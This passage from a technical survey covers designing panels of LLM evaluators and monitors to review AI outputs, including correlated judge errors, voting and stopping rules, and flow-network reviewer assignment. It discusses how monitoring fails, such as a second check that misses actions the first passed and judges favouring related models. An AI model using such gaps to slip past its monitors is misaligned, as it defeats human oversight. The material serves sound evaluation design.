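### Panels that vary the prompt, the model or nothing at all

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, used a much larger panel of 21 judges, made by running seven models with three prompts each. The judges checked 12,726 product descriptions to see whether the text supported a stated attribute, such as the colour silver. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges that used the same model and at 0.34 between judges from different families. With an overall average correlation of 0.36, the 21 judges are worth about 2.6 independent votes.

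Model family did matter here. Three judges from different families, with one prompt each, were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts, so changing the prompt is a poor substitute for changing the model. Nine judges from three families averaged 93.7%, and all 21 reached 95.2%.

Unlike Kohli's panel, this one clearly beat its best member, which scored 92.1%, but the comparison favours the panel. Each description came with a label from the program that generated it. When the panel's majority agreed with that label, as it did for 88.9% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label as correct without review. A judge that disagreed with the panel on one of these products was marked wrong even if it was right. An expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels overturned 12, which suggests that about 2% of all the reference labels are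 wrong and that the panel's mistakes on them were scored as correct. The panel's true lead may therefore be well below three points.

The simplest way to get more votes is to ask one judge several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Repeated votes by the same Qwen3 judge had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes gave little more information than one. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because it was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. But it mostly gave the same answer each time, so its accuracy changed little.

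Yang and colleagues could predict these results by letting the judge's chance of being right vary from item to item. They drew each item's chance from a Beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the judge's overall accuracy and *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1. When *ρ* is close to 1, the judge gets nearly every item either always right or always wrong. Using the Beta model cut the typical prediction error on LLMBar from 7.8 percentage points to 0.8. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than independence would predict.

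The evidence least favorable to panels comes from a task on which judges agreed with one another far more than with the results. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked models to look at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predict which had won a real A/B test, a trial that shows each version to a share of visitors. Sixteen votes by one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, judges that used different models or prompts scored 0.74 to 0.88 with each other and about 0.2 with the outcomes. Human experts did no better. Fifteen practitioners were worth about 1.8 independent votes, and their majority picked the winner in 24 of 50 tests. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells this kind of prediction, but the results are unfavorable to its product. Dooskin labels them exploratory.

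| Study | Panel | Correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges, 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 7 models × 3 prompts | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 votes by one Qwen3 judge | 0.94–0.97 | about 1.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 votes by one MiniMax judge | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Dooskin | 16 votes by one judge | 0.34–0.51 | 1.9–2.6 |
| Dooskin | 15 human experts | 0.54 | 1.8 |

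The rows are only roughly comparable. Dooskin's correlation, for instance, measures how similar the votes on each test were, not how often judges made errors together. The figures for the Qwen3 and MiniMax judges come from applying the formula to the published correlations.

### The 2024 case for diverse panels

These results seem to contradict an influential argument for panels. In 2024, Pat Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. According to Kohli's summary, the panel did better across six datasets.

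The studies disagree mostly because they compare the panel with different judges. Kohli points out that Verga and colleagues compared it with a typical individual judge, whereas the nine-judge study compared it with the best one, which the researcher could identify because the answers were known. Kohli's data support both conclusions. The panel scored 72.0% on MNLI, about the same as the best judge and 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%, which is the expected score from picking one at random.

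A small mixed panel is a sensible default for a company that doesn't yet know which evaluator suits its work, which is the situation Verga and colleagues studied. Once the company has tested the evaluators on known mistakes, the best one alone may work just as well. A panel also limits the effect of any single judge's bias toward its own outputs or those of related models, which matters when an exclusion rule has missed a relationship between models.

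### How many flags should block an output

With more than one evaluator, someone must decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose three evaluators each catch 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 10% of good ones, and their errors are unrelated. The company can block an output after one flag, two or three:

| Flags needed to block | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One (any-flag rule) | 99.2% | 27.1% |
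| Two (majority rule) | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| Three (unanimous flags) | 51.2% | 0.1% |

People often describe the any-flag rule as a requirement for unanimous approval. "Unanimity" can therefore mean the strictest rule, if all evaluators must agree to approve an output, or the most lenient one, if all must agree to block it.

The right choice depends on how common bad outputs are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 50 of every 1,000 code changes are bad, the any-flag rule catches about five more of them than the majority rule, but it blocks about 231 more good changes. The any-flag rule is better only if letting a bad change through does at least 48 times as much harm as blocking a good one. That may be true of a command that deletes a database, but it is unlikely for a spelling mistake in a comment.

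Correlation weakens both effects. If the three evaluators always agreed, every rule would catch 80% of bad outputs and block 10% of good ones, as one evaluator would. Real panels fall between full agreement and independence, so a company that assumes independence when setting its rule will let through more bad outputs than it expects.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested unanimous approval on database queries. Six open-weight models each wrote a query for 82 tasks, and panels of one to six of the same models reviewed the queries. A query passed only if every panel member called it correct. The researchers checked whether each query was correct by running it on ten databases and comparing its output with that of a human-written query.

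Each panel's score was the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of incorrect ones it accepted. The best single judges scored just under 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best panels of two or three did slightly better, still accepting nearly all correct queries but somewhat fewer incorrect ones. Panels of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but also rejected more correct ones, so the extra reviews mostly made the panel stricter rather than better at telling the two apart.

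A panel's makeup mattered as much as its size. Panels with OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were often among the best of their size, and panels with weaker models tended to rank near the bottom. The best panel also varied with the model that wrote the query, which supports testing evaluators separately for each query-writing model. Ullah and Serwadda report that strong models sometimes judged their own queries very well. This is weak evidence for allowing self-review, because the strongest query writers got nearly every task right, leaving few mistakes to catch. The researchers did not test majority voting, so the study can't show whether it works better than the rule they used.

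Critics produce lists of flaws, which someone can combine by applying an any-flag rule to each flaw, keeping every flaw that any critic reports. This finds the most bugs but also collects every critic's false alarms, so it suits cases where a person or another model will check the list.

Exclusion rules can make some of these options impossible. In the company with five coding models, applying all five exclusion rules left A1, B1 and C with two permitted evaluators each, so their changes can't be decided by a majority of three. If the two evaluators disagree, the company must either treat one flag as enough or send the change to a person.

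### More queries where scores vary most

So far every output has received the same number of reviews. A fixed budget usually goes further if some get more than others.

In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) consider a single judge whose scores vary when it rates the same answer again. It may give a simple factual answer the same score every time but rate advice on leadership anywhere from 2 to 5. They divide *B* queries among *K* answers to minimize the largest error in any answer's average score. Each new query goes to the answer with the largest *σ*<sub>i</sub>²/*n*<sub>i</sub>, where *σ*<sub>i</sub>² is the variance of the scores for answer *i* and *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of queries it has had. Each answer ends up with a share of the queries proportional to its variance.

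If two answers have variances of 1 and 9 and the budget is 100 queries, an equal split leaves standard errors of 0.14 and 0.42. Giving them 10 and 90 queries makes both errors 0.32, which lowers the larger error but raises the smaller one. With the method, the worst error scales as √(Σ*σ*<sub>i</sub>²/*B*), apart from a logarithmic factor, compared with √(*Kσ*<sub>max</sub>²/*B*) for an equal split, where *σ*<sub>max</sub>² is the largest variance. The method therefore helps most when a few answers are much harder to score than the rest, and doesn't help when the variances are equal.

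Nobody knows the variances in advance, so the practical version first queries every answer equally often to estimate them. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 answers with two small judges and four qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness. At the same budget, it had a lower worst error than equal allocation in all eight combinations of judge and quality. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness with 50,000 queries, the worst error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 under equal allocation. Saha and colleagues also say the method needs about half as many queries to reach the same error. Their results support this in only four of the eight combinations, where 50,000 adaptive queries did at least as well as 100,000 equally allocated ones.

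The experiment used 50 queries per answer, about 20 of them to estimate the variances. A company that can get only two reviews of each change can't learn much about variance from them. It would have to predict which changes are hard to judge, perhaps from their size or from how much evaluators disagreed about similar earlier changes.

A more serious problem is that repeated queries remove only a judge's random noise. The method assumes that the judge's average score is correct, but the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar were consistently wrong about some items. Their votes on those items hardly varied, so the method would treat the items as easy and give them the fewest reviews. Variance is a good guide to where a judge needs more queries, but not to where a different judge is needed.

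### Cheaper judges first

When several judges are available at different prices, allocating the budget also means choosing which judges to use. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the previous method to this case. The extended method minimises the overall error in the scores, and the user chooses how heavily to weight the worst errors. Each judge *j* has a known price *c*<sub>j</sub> and an unknown variance *σ*<sub>kj</sub>² on each output *k*.

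The best plan is to score each output using only the judge with the lowest *c*<sub>j</sub>*σ*<sub>kj</sub>², the price times the variance. Suppose a small judge costs 1 cent per query and has a variance of 4, while a large one costs 5 cents and has a variance of 1. For 20 cents, the company can average 20 scores from the small judge, with a variance of 0.20, or 4 from the large one, with a variance of 0.25. The small judge is therefore the better choice, but the large one would be better if the small one cost 2 cents per query.

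Assigning each output to the judge with the lowest product conflicts with equal workloads, because a judge that has the lowest product on most outputs would get most of the work. The plan also gives each output only one judge. Exclusion rules are easy to add, since the company can leave forbidden judges out of the comparison for each author. Workload caps are harder, because they force some outputs onto a judge that gives less accuracy for the money.

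The result assumes that every judge's average score equals the true one and that the scores are independent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these strong assumptions are idealised. If judges are biased, using two different ones can help more than the formula implies. If their scores on an output are correlated, averaging 20 queries will remove less noise than the example suggests.

A more common way to save money is to have a cheap evaluator check every output and pass some to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs 1 cent, the expensive one costs 10 cents, and 30% of outputs are passed on, the average cost is 4 cents per output. Kohli describes one such design, *Trust or Escalate* (2025) by Jung and colleagues, which uses a judge's confidence to decide when a person should take over.

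The second check can fix only errors in the outputs it receives. Claude Code's second check covers only flagged actions, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch a dangerous action that the first check let through. To catch those, the company must also send on some of the approvals, either the least confident ones or a random sample. The expensive second evaluator's workload then depends on the cheap first one's decisions, so if the first starts flagging twice as much, the second gets twice the work and may hit its cap.

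### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to stop as soon as the remaining votes can't change the verdict, which doesn't reduce accuracy. Under a majority of three, the third evaluator is needed only if the first two disagree. For judges who are each right 70% of the time and have unrelated errors, that happens 42% of the time, so an output needs 2.42 reviews on average instead of 3. With an error correlation of 0.39, it happens about 26% of the time and the average falls to 2.26. Correlated evaluators save more reviews because they agree more often, but this also makes each extra review less informative. Under an any-flag rule, the company can stop at the first flag, but every output that passes still needs the full set of reviews.

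For numerical scores, a company might keep adding reviews until the standard error of the average falls below a target. But if the evaluators' errors have correlation *ρ*, the standard error never falls below *σ*√*ρ*, where *σ* is a single evaluator's standard error. When *ρ* is 0.39, this limit is 62% of *σ*, and a company with a lower target would add reviews forever. The rule therefore also needs a maximum number of reviews.

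Disagreement among evaluators is a good reason to add another review, but agreement is a weaker reason to stop. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when any of them dissented. In the audit by Scarinci and colleagues, the expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous labels and 12 of the 300 others. Kohli's panel was still wrong 9.1% of the time when it was unanimous, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

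In Dooskin's results, the panel was more accurate when it gave an answer only if one page led by at least 60% of the votes, which happened on about half the tests. Nine votes worked nearly as well as 16 to 20. But in a separate trial with a stricter rule, the panel was unanimous on 33 tests and right on 75.8% of them, while always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 93.9%. The panel also agreed with an earlier panel on all 31 tests where both gave an answer. The trial was too small to settle whether the method works, but it shows that a panel can be unanimous and repeatable and still be less accurate than a trivial rule. A company that stops checking an output once its evaluators agree should still send a sample of the unanimous outputs to a person or a test suite.

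Early stopping also changes how the work is divided among evaluators. Suppose three outside evaluators cover 500 changes a day under the two-then-three rule, with a correlation of 0.39. If they always review in the same order, two of them do 500 reviews each and the third does about 128, nearly all on changes the others disagreed on. Rotating the order gives each evaluator about 376 reviews and a similar mix of easy and hard changes.

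## Computing an assignment with exclusions and workload limits

The company has to find an assignment that follows the exclusion rules and gives each output the required number of reviews. With a handful of models, someone can often do this by hand. But if the resulting plan leaves some outputs short of reviewers, it's hard to know whether a better one exists. The company can find out quickly with flow algorithms, which conferences have long used to match reviewers with papers.

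### Models in a circle

The simplest method is to put the models in a circle and have each one review the outputs of the next model, or of the next two if each output needs two reviews. No model reviews itself as long as there are more models than reviews per output. If all the models produce the same number of outputs, they do the same number of reviews.

*Enginuity* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand engineering diagrams, uses the smallest possible circle: GPT-5.2 Chat and Claude Opus 4.7 score each other's outputs. Both also score the outputs of Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, which aren't judges, and the benchmark reports the average of the two scores. Each judge scores three models, but GPT's and Claude's outputs get only one review, because a second would require a third judge.

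The circle can fail if the company also bars models from reviewing changes by their own family. It may want this rule because judges tend to favour related models, as Awuni and colleagues found. The company with five coding models has two from family A (A1 and A2), two from family B (B1 and B2), and C, and each writes 100 changes a day that need two reviews. On a circle of five, no two models are more than two places apart, so either A1 reviews A2's changes or A2 reviews A1's, whatever the order. But another plan follows the rule and gives every model 200 reviews. C reviews half of the A models' changes and half of the B models'. The B models do the other 300 reviews that the A models' changes need, and the A models do the same for the B models' changes. The A and B models share the reviews of C's changes equally.

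The circle also works well only when authors write similar numbers of changes. If A1 writes 300 changes a day, the others write 100 each, and every change needs one review, then the model before A1 in the circle must do 300 reviews and the others 100 each. With a cap of 200 reviews per model, 100 of A1's changes would go unreviewed, even though the five models could do 1,000 reviews in total and the company needs only 700.

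### Building the flow network

A *flow network* handles both problems. It is a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links (edges), each with a maximum capacity. One unit of flow is one review, and it travels from a starting node, the source, to a final node, the sink. Kobren, Saha and McCallum (2019), in *Paper Matching with Local Fairness Constraints*, describe the construction for conferences, and it works the same way for models:

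1. **From the source to each evaluator**, draw an edge whose capacity is that evaluator's workload cap.
2. **From each evaluator to each output it may review**, draw an edge with a capacity of 1, so that the evaluator reviews the output at most once. If an exclusion rule forbids the pairing, leave the edge out.
3. **From each output to the sink**, draw an edge whose capacity is the number of reviews the output needs.

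An algorithm then finds the largest flow that the edge capacities allow. If that flow fills every edge into the sink, every output has all the reviewers it needs, and the edges from step 2 that carry flow show who reviews what.

*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating and deploying language models in high-stakes fields, has a rule that could be used to decide which edges to draw in step 2. The judge should come from a different family than the model that wrote the output, and should be at least as well equipped to catch errors as that model was to make them. The framework allows that cost or availability may justify exceptions to either condition. In a pool of models that review one another, the second condition would leave the strongest model without a reviewer unless another family had an equally capable model.

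The best-known method for finding the largest flow, Ford–Fulkerson, adds reviews until it can add no more, then looks for a chain of swaps that makes room for another. If the only evaluator allowed to review an output is full, a different evaluator may be able to take one of its other reviews. When no such chain exists, the flow is as large as possible. Because the caps and requirements are whole numbers, the result never splits a review between two evaluators, as the textbook chapter *Applications of Flows and Cuts* explains. Another option is to write the problem as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves. Conferences including NeurIPS and ICML have used this approach, according to *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020).

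Unlike papers at a conference, A1's outputs usually all have the same permitted evaluators, so the company can combine them into one node and give each edge into it a capacity equal to the number of outputs. This reduces the five-model company's output nodes from 500 to five. To recover individual reviews, the company lists A1's reviews evaluator by evaluator and assigns them to the outputs in turn, returning to the first output after the last. Because no evaluator has more of these reviews than A1 has outputs, none reviews the same output twice.

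### Adding prices and minimum loads

The largest flow shows that an acceptable assignment exists, but there are usually many, and some are cheaper or better than others. To choose among them, the company assigns a cost to each edge between an evaluator and an output, then finds the flow with the lowest total cost that still provides every review. Kobren and colleagues use the negative of the match score as the cost, so the lowest-cost flow has the highest total match score.

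A company could instead add the price of a review to the expected harm from the flaws it misses. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious bug, and each missed bug costs $10. A small evaluator that costs 3 cents per review and misses 20% of bugs has an expected total of 3 + 10 = 13 cents per review. A large one that costs 10 cents and misses 10% of bugs has an expected total of 10 + 5 = 15 cents, so the small one is better. If a missed bug costs $20, the totals become 23 and 20 cents, and the large one is better.

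This calculation treats each review separately. Two evaluators whose errors overlap will together miss more bugs than two equally good ones whose errors are unrelated, but both pairs have the same cost in the network. The calculation therefore needs a separate rule about which evaluators may review the same output.

The company can also replace an exclusion rule with a penalty if it is willing to break the rule. At AAAI 2021, match scores ranged from 0 to 1, and Leyton-Brown and colleagues set penalties on the same scale. A penalty of 0.1 means the software will accept a match up to 0.1 points worse to keep the rule. If the penalty for a same-family review is larger than anything the software could gain elsewhere by assigning one, it will assign as few of these reviews as possible.

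Some organisers also set a minimum load for each reviewer. Kobren and colleagues meet these minimums in two stages. The first stage caps each reviewer at its minimum load and fills those places. The second raises the caps to their normal level and assigns the remaining reviews. Because the second stage can't change the first stage's assignments, this method can miss better plans. A linear program can instead handle the minimum and maximum loads together.

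Minimum loads can substantially lower the total match score. At a medical imaging conference with 177 reviewers and 118 papers, each paper needed three reviews, an average of exactly two per reviewer. When Kobren and colleagues maximised the total match score without a minimum, some reviewers got four papers and others got none. Requiring at least two papers each evened out the work but cut the total score by about a quarter and left at least one paper with a score of 0. A company using models as evaluators has less reason to keep them equally busy, since there are no human reviewers to resent an uneven workload, but a small minimum can provide enough recent reviews to check whether each evaluator still works well.

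### Reviewers from different families

The network so far prevents evaluators from reviewing their own family's outputs, but it may still assign an output two reviewers from the same family. To prevent this, the company adds a node for each combination of output and family. The family's evaluators connect to this node instead of to the output, and an edge with a capacity of 1 connects the node to the output, so the output receives at most one review from each family. If the company has combined each author's outputs into one node, that edge's capacity is the author's number of outputs, and the company deals out the reviews family by family.

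Jecmen and colleagues studied the same requirement for conferences that want at most one reviewer per institution on each paper. They showed that an efficient algorithm exists whenever the reviewers divide into separate groups. If any pairs can be forbidden, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Model families are separate groups, but forbidding pairs above a similarity threshold may not divide the models this way. For example, B1 may make similar mistakes to C, and C to D, while B1 and D make quite different ones. Putting all three in one group would wrongly prevent B1 and D from being assigned to the same output.

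With thousands of reviewers, this is a serious obstacle. AAAI's organisers, who wanted to avoid pairing co-authors as reviewers, first solved the assignment without that preference. They then repeatedly added penalties for the co-author pairs that appeared and solved it again. The number of such pairs stopped falling after eight rounds. A company with six models has only 15 possible pairs, so it can list the acceptable ones and use an integer program (a linear program restricted to whole numbers) to choose how many of each author's outputs go to each pair.

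### When no assignment exists

If the largest flow is too small, the network also shows why. A *cut* divides the nodes into two groups, one containing the source and the other the sink. Every review has to cross from the source's group to the sink's, so the flow cannot exceed the cut's capacity, which is the total capacity of the edges that cross in that direction. The largest flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut, and the edges in that cut are the bottleneck.

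In the earlier case where only A1, B1 and C were good enough to review, with a cap of 350 each, the largest flow is 950 of the 1,000 reviews needed. One of the smallest cuts consists of C's cap of 350, the 300 reviews A1 is permitted to do and the 300 B1 is permitted to do. A1's and B1's caps aren't in this cut, so raising them wouldn't help.

The same reasoning gives a quick test for any family, before anyone runs an algorithm. Let there be *N* outputs that need *k* reviews each, and let *C* be the total review capacity. Family *F* writes *N*<sub>F</sub> of the outputs and has *C*<sub>F</sub> of the capacity. Put the source, *F*'s evaluators and the other families' outputs in the first group, and everything else in the second. Two sets of edges cross the cut:

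- from the source to the other families' evaluators, with a capacity of *C* − *C*<sub>F</sub>
- from the other families' outputs to the sink, with a capacity of *k*(*N* − *N*<sub>F</sub>)

No edges run from *F*'s evaluators to *F*'s outputs, because the exclusion rule removed them. A complete assignment has *kN* reviews, so

*kN* ≤ (*C* − *C*<sub>F</sub>) + *k*(*N* − *N*<sub>F</sub>), which simplifies to *kN*<sub>F</sub> ≤ *C* − *C*<sub>F</sub>.

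In other words, the other families need enough capacity to review everything that *F* writes. If the company uses its capacity fully, *C* equals *kN*, and dividing by it gives

*N*<sub>F</sub>/*N* + *C*<sub>F</sub>/*C* ≤ 1.

For every output to be reviewed by a model from another family, each family's share of the outputs plus its share of the review capacity must not exceed 1. For example, if one developer's models write 70% of a company's code and provide 40% of its review capacity, the sum is 1.1, and a tenth of the reviews cannot take place. The company can fix this by adding evaluators from other developers, but not by adding more from the same one. If the company has spare review capacity, the first term in the sum becomes the family's share of the outputs times the fraction of total capacity that the reviews need.

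When each output needs only one review, an assignment exists if every family passes this test and total capacity is sufficient. No other bottleneck is possible because every evaluator can review at least one output in any set that spans two or more families.

Requiring an output's reviewers to come from different families makes the test stricter. Family *F* can then review each of the other families' outputs only once, so it can do at most *N* − *N*<sub>F</sub> reviews. If the company needs all of *F*'s capacity, then *C*<sub>F</sub> ≤ *N* − *N*<sub>F</sub>, and dividing by *N* gives

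*N*<sub>F</sub>/*N* + *k* × *C*<sub>F</sub>/*C* ≤ 1.

With two reviews per output, the family's share of capacity now counts twice.

### Six models with no capacity to spare

In a larger example, six models (A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and D1) come from four families, and each writes 20 outputs. Every output needs two reviewers from different families, neither of them the author's. Each model can do up to 40 reviews, so the six can do 240 in total, exactly the number the 120 outputs need.

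Families A and B each write a third of the outputs and have a third of the capacity. Each passes the first test easily, with a sum of 2/3, but only just passes the stricter one, since 1/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 1. For C and D, the stricter sum is only 1/2.

The family rules determine most of the plan:

1. **A's 40 outputs** each need reviewers from two of the families B, C and D. Only one can come from B, so at least 40 reviews must come from C1 and D1.
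2. **B's 40 outputs** also need at least 40 reviews from C1 and D1, for the same reason. That makes 80, which is all that C1 and D1 can do.
3. **The other review of each A and B output** must therefore come from the other of these two families. The B models do 40 reviews of A's outputs, and the A models do 40 of B's.
4. **C1's and D1's 40 outputs** have only A and B models left to review them. Each output gets one reviewer from each family, which adds 40 reviews for the A models and 40 for the B models.

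The A models now have 80 reviews between them, as do the B models, so all the capacity is in use. One way to divide the work is:

| Evaluator | A1's outputs | A2's outputs | B1's outputs | B2's outputs | C1's outputs | D1's outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | – | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| A2 | – | – | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| B1 | 0 | 20 | – | – | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| B2 | 20 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 20 | 40 |
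| C1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | – | 0 | 40 |
| D1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | – | 40 |
| Reviews received | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 240 |

In this plan, the models form a circle in the order A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, D1, and each reviews the next two. No model reviews a relative because relatives are three places apart, on opposite sides of the circle, which wasn't possible with five models.

The circle no longer balances the workload once models write different numbers of outputs. If A1 writes 25 outputs and A2 writes 15, the circle gives B2 and D1 45 reviews each, and B1 and C1 35 each. Solving the flow network still produces a plan in which every model does 40 reviews, with five reviews of A1's outputs moved from B2 to B1 and five from D1 to C1.

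The plan has no spare capacity if a model such as D1 goes offline. Raising the A and B models' caps would not reduce the 80 reviews that C1 and D1 have to do, because those reviews come from the requirement for two different families. The company would have to raise C1's or D1's cap or add a model from a fifth family to create spare capacity for those reviews.

### What conference systems add

Choosing the assignment with the highest total score can leave a few papers with very poor reviewers. *PeerReview4All* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2018) gives an example with three papers that need one reviewer each. Reviewer 1 scores 1 on every paper. Reviewer 2 scores 0 on papers *a* and *b*, and 0.2 on *c*. Reviewer 3 scores 0.25 on *a* and *b*, and 0.5 on *c*. The assignment with the highest total, 1.5, gives reviewer 2 a paper on which it scores 0. Giving reviewer 2 paper *c* instead lowers the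 total to 1.45, but every paper then has a reviewer who scores at least 0.2.

PeerReview4All is designed to make the worst-served paper's total score as high as possible. It starts with no edges between reviewers and papers and adds them from the best match down, computing the maximum flow each time. It stops as soon as every paper can get enough reviewers, so the weakest match in the plan is as strong as possible. If each paper needs three reviewers, the algorithm builds three plans by securing one, two or three strong reviewers per paper and then filling any remaining places. It keeps the plan with the highest total score for the worst-served paper, fixes that paper's reviewers, and repeats the process for the rest.

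Finding the fairest plan is NP-hard, so the algorithm doesn't always find it. With *k* reviewers per paper, the worst-served paper gets at least 1/*k* of the best possible score. With one reviewer per paper, the plan is optimal.

Stelmakh and colleagues handle conflicts of interest by giving forbidden pairs a score of minus infinity. An algorithm that adds edges from best to worst would add those pairs last, but it would still add them if it couldn't otherwise find enough reviewers. A large conference is unlikely to run that short of reviewers, but a company with six models could. Anyone assigning reviewers from a small pool of models should leave the forbidden edges out altogether, so that the algorithm reports a shortage instead of assigning a forbidden pair.

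Kobren and colleagues instead set a minimum total score that every paper should reach, then look for the highest overall total. This problem is also NP-hard, and they offer two approximate methods. FairIR repeatedly solves a linear program and rounds the results. FairFlow is faster and moves reviewers from papers with high total scores to papers with low ones. The table shows their results for a computer vision conference with 1,373 reviewers and 2,623 papers. Each paper had three reviewers, each scored between 0 and 1, so its total could be at most 3.

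| Method | Total score | Worst-served paper | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 5,444 | 0.00 | 47 seconds |
| FairIR | 5,373 | 0.27 | 10 minutes |
| PeerReview4All (one round) | 5,134 | 0.77 | 54 minutes |
| FairFlow | 4,445 | 0.77 | 4 minutes |

FairIR raised the worst-served paper above zero and lowered the total by about 1%. PeerReview4All did much more for that paper but lowered the total by about 6%. FairFlow did as well as PeerReview4All for the worst-served paper but lowered the total by 18%. Speed matters little with a handful of models, so a company could solve the exact problem with an integer program.

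The case for this kind of fairness is less clear for a company. Someone who submits a paper can reasonably object to an incompetent reviewer, but a company mainly wants to prevent harm. Suppose evaluator X finds 90% of the bugs in A1's code and 60% of those in B1's, while evaluator Y finds 65% and 40%. Each evaluator can take one author. Giving A1's code to X and B1's to Y finds 65% of bugs on average, but only 40% of B1's. Swapping them finds 62.5% on average and at least 60% for each author. If bugs are equally common and harmful in both authors' code, the first plan is better. If B1's bugs do twice as much harm, the second is better, and a company that knows this can give those bugs more weight in the assignment without adding a separate fairness rule. A minimum score is most useful when nobody knows how much harm each author's mistakes could do.

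*Soft caps* are easier to adopt. AAAI let its senior reviewers exceed limits of 8, 12, 16 and 20 papers, with each limit adding a penalty of 0.05 points for every paper beyond it. The ninth paper therefore carried a penalty of 0.05 points, the thirteenth 0.10 and the seventeenth 0.15. Each paper beyond 24 added a further 0.5 points, which was enough that the software never assigned anyone more than 24. In a flow network, the company can replace the edge from the source to an evaluator with several parallel edges, such as one for the first 200 reviews with no penalty and another for the next 50 with a small penalty. The minimum-cost flow uses the edge without a penalty first, so the evaluator takes on extra work only when the alternatives are worse.

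AAAI also rewarded variety among a paper's reviewers without requiring it, giving the paper 0.1 points for each geographic region they came from. If requiring different model families would leave too many outputs without enough reviews, a company could instead reward each additional family among an output's reviewers.

### Outputs that arrive one at a time

These methods need the full list of outputs in advance. When outputs arrive in a stream, the usual rule is to give each one to the permitted evaluator with the least work so far. *The Competitiveness of Online Assignments* (Azar, Naor and Rom, 1995) describes the general problem of balancing load across servers when customers arrive one by one and only some servers can help each customer.

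Without exclusions, the rule works reasonably well. *Resource Augmentation in Load Balancing* guarantees that with *m* machines (here, evaluators), the highest load is at most 2 − 1/*m* times what it would be under the best plan made with full knowledge of future tasks. For six evaluators, that is about 1.83 times. With exclusions, the guarantee is weaker because the worst-case ratio grows with the logarithm of the number of evaluators.

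For example, A1 and C1 are the only evaluators, each can do 40 reviews a day, and every output needs one review. In the morning B1 writes 40 outputs, and the rule divides them equally between A1 and C1. In the afternoon A1 writes 40 outputs, which only C1 may review. C1 can review only 20 more, so the other 20 go unreviewed, even though A1 could still do 20 reviews. If A1 had reviewed all of B1's outputs, C1 could have reviewed all of A1's.

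The company can avoid this by solving the flow network in advance for the number of outputs it expects from each author, then using the result as a standing rule for assigning work. In the six-model example, C1 and D1 have to save all their capacity for outputs by A and B models. When one of C1's outputs arrives, the company should send it to one A model and one B model, even if D1 is idle. The least-loaded rule is still useful for choosing between evaluators with the same role, such as B1 and B2. If actual volumes differ from the forecast, the company can solve the network again with the remaining capacity.

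If reviews can wait, the company can also collect outputs for a few minutes and assign them together. AAAI did something similar on a larger scale. In the first phase, it assigned two reviewers to each paper. In the second phase, it kept those reviewers in place, raised the caps, and solved the assignment problem again for the papers still under consideration.

The best measure of "least work" depends on the kind of review. It is the total work so far for critics and judges with a daily budget, but the number of actions currently waiting matters more for a monitor that holds up an agent. A monitor may also need to stay with one agent for a whole session, since a replacement would have to reread the earlier actions. In *On-line load balancing* (1992), Azar, Broder and Karlin studied a close equivalent in which only some servers can take each task, its duration is unknown, and it cannot move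 once assigned. A company with long sessions should therefore keep some capacity free on every monitor, because it can't correct an uneven load until a session ends.

Two plans with the same maximum load can also divide the remaining work very differently among the other evaluators. In *Fair Online Load Balancing*, Buchbinder and Naor therefore judge assignments by more than the load on the busiest server. For a company, this matters mainly when several evaluators are close to their caps, because if one breaks down, its work would overload the others.

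### Counting tokens instead of reviews

One review can take far more work than another. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 as judges and sends any case on which their labels differ to GPT-6 Astra. Each call can produce up to 128,000 tokens, or 131,072 for Sol, and the software makes up to three attempts if a request fails or returns an invalid judgment. A review by Claude could produce anything from a short answer to 384,000 tokens. Repeated scoring also adds to the load. *MERCI Cards* has the judge score each result several times, generating a new response each time instead of reusing a stored one.

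When workload is capped in tokens, the flow algorithm may split a review between evaluators. If two evaluators can each use 100,000 tokens and three reviews need 60,000 each, the total of 180,000 is below the combined cap of 200,000. But each evaluator has room for only one whole review, so the third fits only if they split it.

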